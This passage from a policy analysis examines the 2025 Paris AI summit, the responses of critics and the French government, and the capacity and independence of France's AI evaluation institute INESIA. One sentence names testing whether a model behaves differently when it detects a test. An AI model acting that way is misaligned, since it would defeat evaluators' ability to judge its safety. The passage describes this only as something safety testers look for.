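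The United States may have influenced that draft. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that American officials had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre, lists the same objections. If the report is right, France kept two of the three subjects against American wishes, since the statement refers repeatedly to the environment and the UN. Existential risk does not appear in the statement. It is unclear whether Washington had it removed or France never included it.

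### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. By May, the Foreign Ministry counted 64 signatory countries and organisations. Of the countries at Bletchley, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines were not among the signatories.

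The British government said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. This objection overlaps with the safety critics' complaint but is narrower. Days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

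The United States gave no formal reason for not signing the summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. CSIS reports that the US government disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the refusals to sign on the statement's weakness. Davies's Euronews report, *'Devoid of any meaning'*, quotes him calling the statement a step backwards, and his institute had urged countries not to sign it. His explanation partly fits Britain but not the United States. A stronger passage on catastrophic risk might have made Britain more willing to sign, but would almost certainly have made the United States less willing.

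### The critics' arguments

Bengio, Tegmark and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mostly argued that the matter was urgent. Bengio wrote that science shows major risks soon enough that leaders must take them much more seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" given the pace of the technology. He wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks, the economic upheaval ahead, and keeping democracies in the lead. Anthropic would benefit commercially from that last aim, so his position was not simply the opposite of Macron's.

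Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against widening the agenda because the UN, the OECD and the G20 already discussed the broader social effects of AI. He thought Bletchley had been useful because it dealt with advanced models and extreme risks, and that by broadening the summit, France had removed the dedicated forum for those subjects without replacing it. In his view, the organisers had "excised" the discussion of risk and given little attention even to present-day harms. He admitted that he and others had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing.

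Torchio, by contrast, called Macron's wider ambitions "commendable" and approved of including climate and energy. She objected that the leaders made no substantial commitments on safety even though the final scientific report was available. Her objection is harder for the organisers to answer, because a summit with five themes and more than 1,000 guests had room for a session on that report in the main hall.

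Transformer complained about favouritism as well as safety. Its article describes endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups, and mentions Cédric O's part in founding Mistral. The signatories in Paris did mention the companies' commitments, so the article overstates the case when it claims that the summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely, but it is right that the signatories built nothing on those commitments.

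Other critics wanted neither Macron's agenda nor Bletchley's focus on dangers such as engineered viruses. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies how algorithms affect society. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they objected to the belief that Europe needs lighter regulation and ever larger models and data centres. In their view, such models consume huge amounts of energy and water, rely on workers in precarious conditions, and enrich a handful of companies. They welcomed Current AI, a new foundation for AI in the public interest, but refused to join France's Coalition for Sustainable AI because its members accepted no enforceable obligations.

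Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique told Euronews that so many countries could agree only on platitudes. She said they had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

### The government's defence

Chappaz called the summit an immense success. She told deputies that France had invited countries from around the world, not only those that develop advanced models, because a few large companies should not control such a powerful technology. The Foreign Ministry presented the statement as a common vision shared by rich and developing countries. This is a serious argument, because people in countries without AI companies will also live with the consequences of AI.

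She was less accurate about the result, saying that the joint declaration aimed to govern the use of algorithms in sensitive fields. The leaders' statement contains no such aim. She may have been thinking of a separate declaration on human control over AI-enabled weapons, one of many that governments adopted at the summit. On model safety, she pointed to the new evaluation institute, INESIA.

The Foreign Ministry's summary lists "the most extreme risks" among the problems that require ambitious international action. Yet the results it describes mainly concern public-interest AI, the environment and international governance. Current AI comes closest to addressing severe risks. It started with €400 million and may fund safety tools, along with work on languages, child protection and data sharing.

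The Cour des comptes also judged the summit a success and said it had confirmed France's leading role on the international stage. The auditors cited the attendance, the texts adopted, the new foundation and the investment. They did not assess whether the summit had reduced any danger, so their verdict does not contradict the safety critics. They also observed that France's top leaders had talked more about French excellence in AI than about the economic and social upheaval AI will cause.

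In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), an essay for Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, welcomed the summit's shift away from safety. He considers human extinction a speculative worry that distracts from real dangers, among which he lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and bias. He wants public institutes to keep testing models for these dangers, and he regretted that the United States and Britain had not signed the summit's declaration. But the declaration he welcomed addresses disinformation and omits the weapons and cyberattacks on his list.

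### The President's summit and the ministry's part in it

Most of the decisions behind the summit came from outside the Economy Ministry, though the ministry's critics sometimes cite the summit as evidence against it. Bouverot told deputies that the President had decided to hold it. The President also announced the investments and set the tone with his slogan "plug, baby, plug", an invitation to use French nuclear power. The Prime Minister chaired the ministerial committee that met beforehand. The government's press kit, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025), described AI as a race in which France and Europe could not let themselves fall behind.

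The Foreign Ministry co-led the work on governance, and the Ministry for Ecological Transition launched the sustainability coalition. In its summary, the Foreign Ministry credits the Economy Ministry only with its usual work on the French AI industry and the national strategy. Chappaz, whose post was attached to the Economy Ministry, defended the summit in Parliament.

None of this shows that the DGE chose the themes or moved Bengio's report to a side room. Transformer and the RUSI commentators blame Macron, Bouverot or France as a whole. The summit is better evidence that Macron shared the ministry's priorities than that the ministry imposed them on him.

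India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, again leaving safety out of the name. Wildeford had expected India to repeat what he saw as France's mistakes. Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against trying to return the series to Bletchley's goals, arguing that a summit that mixed extreme risks with every other concern would produce only watered-down results. He wanted governments to pursue safety through separate talks, starting with the countries that build and test the most advanced models.

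## INESIA, its means and its independence

When Clara Chappaz defended the Paris summit in Parliament, she cited INESIA in response to concerns about model safety. She had announced the institute on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit opened. It represents France in an international network of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. France and nine other founding members had launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, before France had an institute of its own.

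Critics consider INESIA too small for its job, and they doubt that a body steered partly by an industry directorate would publish bad news about a French company.

### Who belongs to it and what it is for

INESIA combines four existing bodies: ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; PEReN, the regulators' technical unit; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; and LNE, the national metrology laboratory, which tests and certifies products. The government brought them together "without creating a new legal structure", according to Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad.

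The SGDSN, on the security side, and the DGE, on the industry side, steer the group jointly, but the Economy Ministry has ties to three of its four members. PEReN sits under the DGE's director-general, LNE is a public body attached to the ministry, and Inria answers to both the Economy and Research Ministries. The fourth member, ANSSI, belongs to the SGDSN.

LNE (2025) lists three missions for the institute: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The second comes closest to what safety researchers want, but "securing" could mean either protecting a model from theft or protecting people from what it can do.

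LNE has the longest experience of testing, having worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations in language processing, image processing and robotics. That is useful training in how to design a fair test, but finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, takes other skills and often specialists from outside computing.

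The government mostly explained INESIA as a way to build trust in AI. Chappaz said it would "enable all the people to use AI in confidence", according to Indiplomacy. The press kit of the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle presents the institute as the last step in "taming" AI, after education, a role for workers and unions in regulation, and public discussions in "AI cafés". LNE also calls public trust fundamental to the spread of AI.

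Critics can read the trust argument as marketing, since an institute that exists to reassure people is in an awkward position when it finds something alarming. But the argument can also support independence. Passengers trust aircraft partly because investigators publish the causes of crashes, including those that embarrass the manufacturer. Whether the argument supports independence in INESIA's case depends on whether the institute may publish findings that embarrass AI developers.

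### Working without a legal personality

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot employ people, sign contracts, own equipment or receive a state grant in its own name. A researcher who wants to work for it needs a job at one of its four members, on that member's terms, and the member can move its staff to other work when it is short of people.

ANSSI has plenty of other work. *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement* (Cadic and Vallet, 2025), a Senate opinion on the 2026 budget, reports that the agency received 4,386 reports of security events in 2024, 15% more than the year before. Its staff was to grow from 656 at the start of 2025 to 668 in 2026. The two senators link those 12 posts to the national cybersecurity strategy and new European rules on protecting networks and critical services, and do not mention AI evaluation.

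INESIA's budget and headcount are hard to find. Cadic and Vallet's table divides the SGDSN's €318 million for 2026 among ANSSI, the operator of classified government networks, the service against foreign digital interference (Viginum) and a remainder, with no line for INESIA. Non-salary spending was to rise by €10.2 million. Secret technical programmes shared between ministries were to get €10.4 million more and a defence studies institute €0.5 million less, which leaves about €0.3 million for all other changes. The 2025 figures may already have included some money for INESIA, but the SGDSN's 2026 budget had almost no room for a new testing laboratory.

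The SGDSN was already short of money. Its head told senators in November 2025 that the year's original budget could not cover the salaries of all its staff, and the government had to add €5 million. LNE writes that the France 2030 investment plan supports INESIA. Such plans can pay for projects and equipment, but are a less secure way to fund a permanent team.

Another difficulty is that INESIA needs the developer's consent to test a model before its release, because the AI Act gives the European AI Office, not INESIA, the power to demand access to general-purpose models. The British institute also relies on agreements with companies. Those agreements looked more fragile after September 2026, when Washington refused to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models for independent evaluation, according to *Washington refuse qu'Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA*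 (Saillofest, 2026). The American government would reportedly get the first access to new models.

If that policy lasts, INESIA will find it easiest to examine models with public weights and models from companies based in France. Mistral fits both descriptions. It is therefore the developer that French officials can most easily persuade to cooperate, and it is also the one the DGE most wants to succeed.

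INESIA lacks the CNIL's independence from ministers because it is a partnership of bodies that mostly answer to them. Inria's scientists have academic freedom, so they could still publish an unwelcome result in a journal. That result would carry less weight than a finding from INESIA itself, and access agreements with developers often restrict what testers may reveal.

Security rules can also hinder open research. Restricted zones limit who may enter a laboratory, though they don't govern what its researchers may publish. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2026), Arnaud Saint-Martin, a deputy from La France insoumise, complained that these zones were turning institutes such as Inria into "bunkers" under the SGDSN's supervision. Agnès Romatet-Espagne, who directs the SGDSN's international, strategic and technological affairs,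 replied that the procedure allowed appeals and that only 2% of requests were refused.

### The authority France did not create

Before INESIA existed, Milo Rignell of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, proposed a different model, a dedicated AI authority. In *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, he pointed out that AI systems connected to the internet could now act autonomously on the outside world. He wrote that people were beginning to understand what the technology could do and that it was time to act.

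In 2024, the government's AI commission advised against a single "AI Safety Office". That advice was about enforcing the AI Act, which is a different job from testing advanced models. A country can spread enforcement across many regulators and still have one strong laboratory that all of them use.

Inria and LNE announced a joint evaluation centre in 2024. Both later joined INESIA, where ANSSI added its knowledge of cyberattacks and PEReN its links to regulators. The government thus expanded an existing plan for cooperation rather than creating the authority Rignell had suggested.

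A network can start work at once, with people who already have laboratories and security clearances, and it does not compete with its own members for scarce specialists. France also has many public bodies with overlapping duties, and another agency could have added to the overlap. Cadic and Vallet ask every year for a clearer organisation of the cybersecurity agencies.

But a network needs someone who can set priorities when its members disagree. ANSSI may want to test a model's ability to break into computers, while LNE may prefer a test it can turn into a certificate. LNE also sells services to industry, and its announcement of INESIA ends with an invitation to discover its services for complying with the AI Act. That is normal for a testing laboratory, but INESIA could end up evaluating a company that pays LNE for certification.

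### How modest it is

The obvious comparison for INESIA is Britain's AI Security Institute. It grew out of a taskforce that received an initial £100 million from the government in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024, six months after its launch, it published its first test results, on five unnamed models. That November it published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it and its American counterpart had tested before release.

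Like INESIA, the British institute has no legal personality, because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It still has its own director, recruits under its own name and has money set aside for its work. A government can therefore arrange all of this inside a ministry, and INESIA's legal status explains less than critics might think.

Other countries have spent much less than Britain. In 2024, Canada committed 50 million Canadian dollars to its institute over five years, which is about a sixth of Britain's initial funding per year if Britain's is spread over three years. INESIA may therefore be fairly ordinary within the rest of the network, though it looks modest next to Britain's institute. However, France presents itself as one of the world's leading AI powers, so critics can reasonably hold it to a higher standard than countries that do not.

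The largest recent sum for this kind of work in France went to research. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The money comes through France 2030 and is not part of INESIA's budget, since Inria runs the programme as the national agency coordinating digital research.

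The amount is close to the €15 million over five years that the government's AI commission recommended in 2024 for evaluation. This research is badly needed, because scientists still disagree about how to test for many dangerous abilities. But the research does not give France a team that can examine a new model in the week before its release.

In August 2026 ANSSI, one of INESIA's four members, launched a tender for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). The agency was receiving many requests to assess products containing AI. Asking outsiders to check a method is good practice, but the tender also means that ANSSI was still working out how to evaluate AI about 19 months after INESIA's launch.

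### Whether it would fault a national champion

Suppose that, a week before Mistral was to sign a large contract, INESIA found that the company's new model gave dangerous help to hackers. The DGE, whose job is to help French companies grow, would have a say in the institute. It could delay publication without suppressing the result, by asking for more tests or suggesting that INESIA tell the company privately first, and each request might sound reasonable. This objection is about incentives, so it would hold even if the DGE had never interfered with a finding.

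Other countries also place their AI institutes in departments with economic responsibilities. The American institute belongs to the Department of Commerce, and Canada's to the department responsible for industry and economic development. Britain's belongs to a department that also promotes British technology companies, although the best-known models it has tested are American. The United States has far more at stake commercially than France, and its decision on Anthropic and OpenAI shows that a government can restrict outside testing without putting an industry directorate in charge of that testing.

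Defenders of INESIA's arrangement usually argue that the SGDSN acts as a counterweight. Romatet-Espagne told the Assemblée nationale in May 2026 that other ministries see the SGDSN as an arbiter because it does not defend any one ministry's interests. Her deputy, Yann Briand, said it could bring all the ministries together with the Prime Minister's authority and force them to find a solution.

There is some evidence that the state will act against a French company. The same hearing dealt with Sermat, a manufacturer accused in the press of continuing to sell components for Israeli drones. Romatet-Espagne said the authorities had suspended the company's export licences as soon as they received worrying information, pending a customs investigation. But Sermat is not a national champion, and the state has legal powers over arms exports that INESIA lacks over AI models.

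She also called the SGDSN a "consensus factory", which fits poorly with the idea of an arbiter that can overrule the DGE. A body that works by consensus needs the DGE's agreement, and the mildest wording is often the easiest to agree on.

Senator Olivier Cadic raised a related worry about Viginum, another SGDSN service, in a debate recorded in his and Vallet's opinion. He said Viginum could show how TikTok had lifted a Romanian presidential candidate from 1.5% to 24% in a few weeks, and asked who was examining the same question for a candidate of the Rassemblement national, a French party. Senator Stéphane Ravier objected that the candidate had campaigned democratically. Viginum's remit is foreign interference, which partly explains the difference. But security services are organised to look for threats from abroad, so INESIA could also end up testing Chinese and American models closely while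 treating French ones as assets to protect.

The government could reduce the problem without creating an agency. It could require INESIA to publish its results by a fixed deadline and apply the same tests to every developer, and it could keep the DGE out of decisions about individual models. The DGE could still help set the institute's general programme, where its knowledge of industry is useful.

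### The security turn of late 2026

On 14 October 2026 Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI, which placed it alongside nuclear matters and space, according to *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (Loupia, 2026). The President chairs this council, its discussions are secret, and the SGDSN prepares its meetings. The economy minister also has a seat on it.

The President then invited European researchers, practitioners and industrialists to a meeting at the Élysée on 9 November, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The meeting had AI safety in its title, whereas the organisers of the Paris summit 21 months earlier had given the International AI Safety Report a side event.

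INESIA published its first work on 7 December, more than 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and trying to gain influence in AI safety through its institute's expertise. On this account, safety has become another field in which France can compete. Even an industry-minded government therefore has a reason to fund INESIA, but also a reason to prefer publications that make French expertise look good.

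These events suggest that the President and the SGDSN are taking a larger role in AI safety. They are weaker evidence that Bercy is losing control of it, because a council and a meeting do not by themselves change who steers INESIA or pays its staff. The change of emphasis seems recent. In May, when a deputy asked Romatet-Espagne what she expected by 2030 given the progress of AI, she discussed Russia, intermediaries and combined attacks at length, but not AI.

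Attention at the top does not guarantee action either. Loupia points out that, almost two years after the European deadline, security obligations for many companies still depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had not debated in full session. Cadic had warned a year earlier that the delay exposed France to a €50 million fine, about twice the SGDSN's budget increase for 2026.

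Safety groups might welcome a stronger SGDSN, since it has no companies to promote and understands weapons and cyberattacks, but it would probably be less open. Cadic complained that the SGDSN had not answered several of his questions or published strategies it had promised the year before, and he called ANSSI's "radio silence" about large attacks on public bodies worrying. An institute run this way might test Mistral's models more severely than the DGE would like, but report its findings only to the government.
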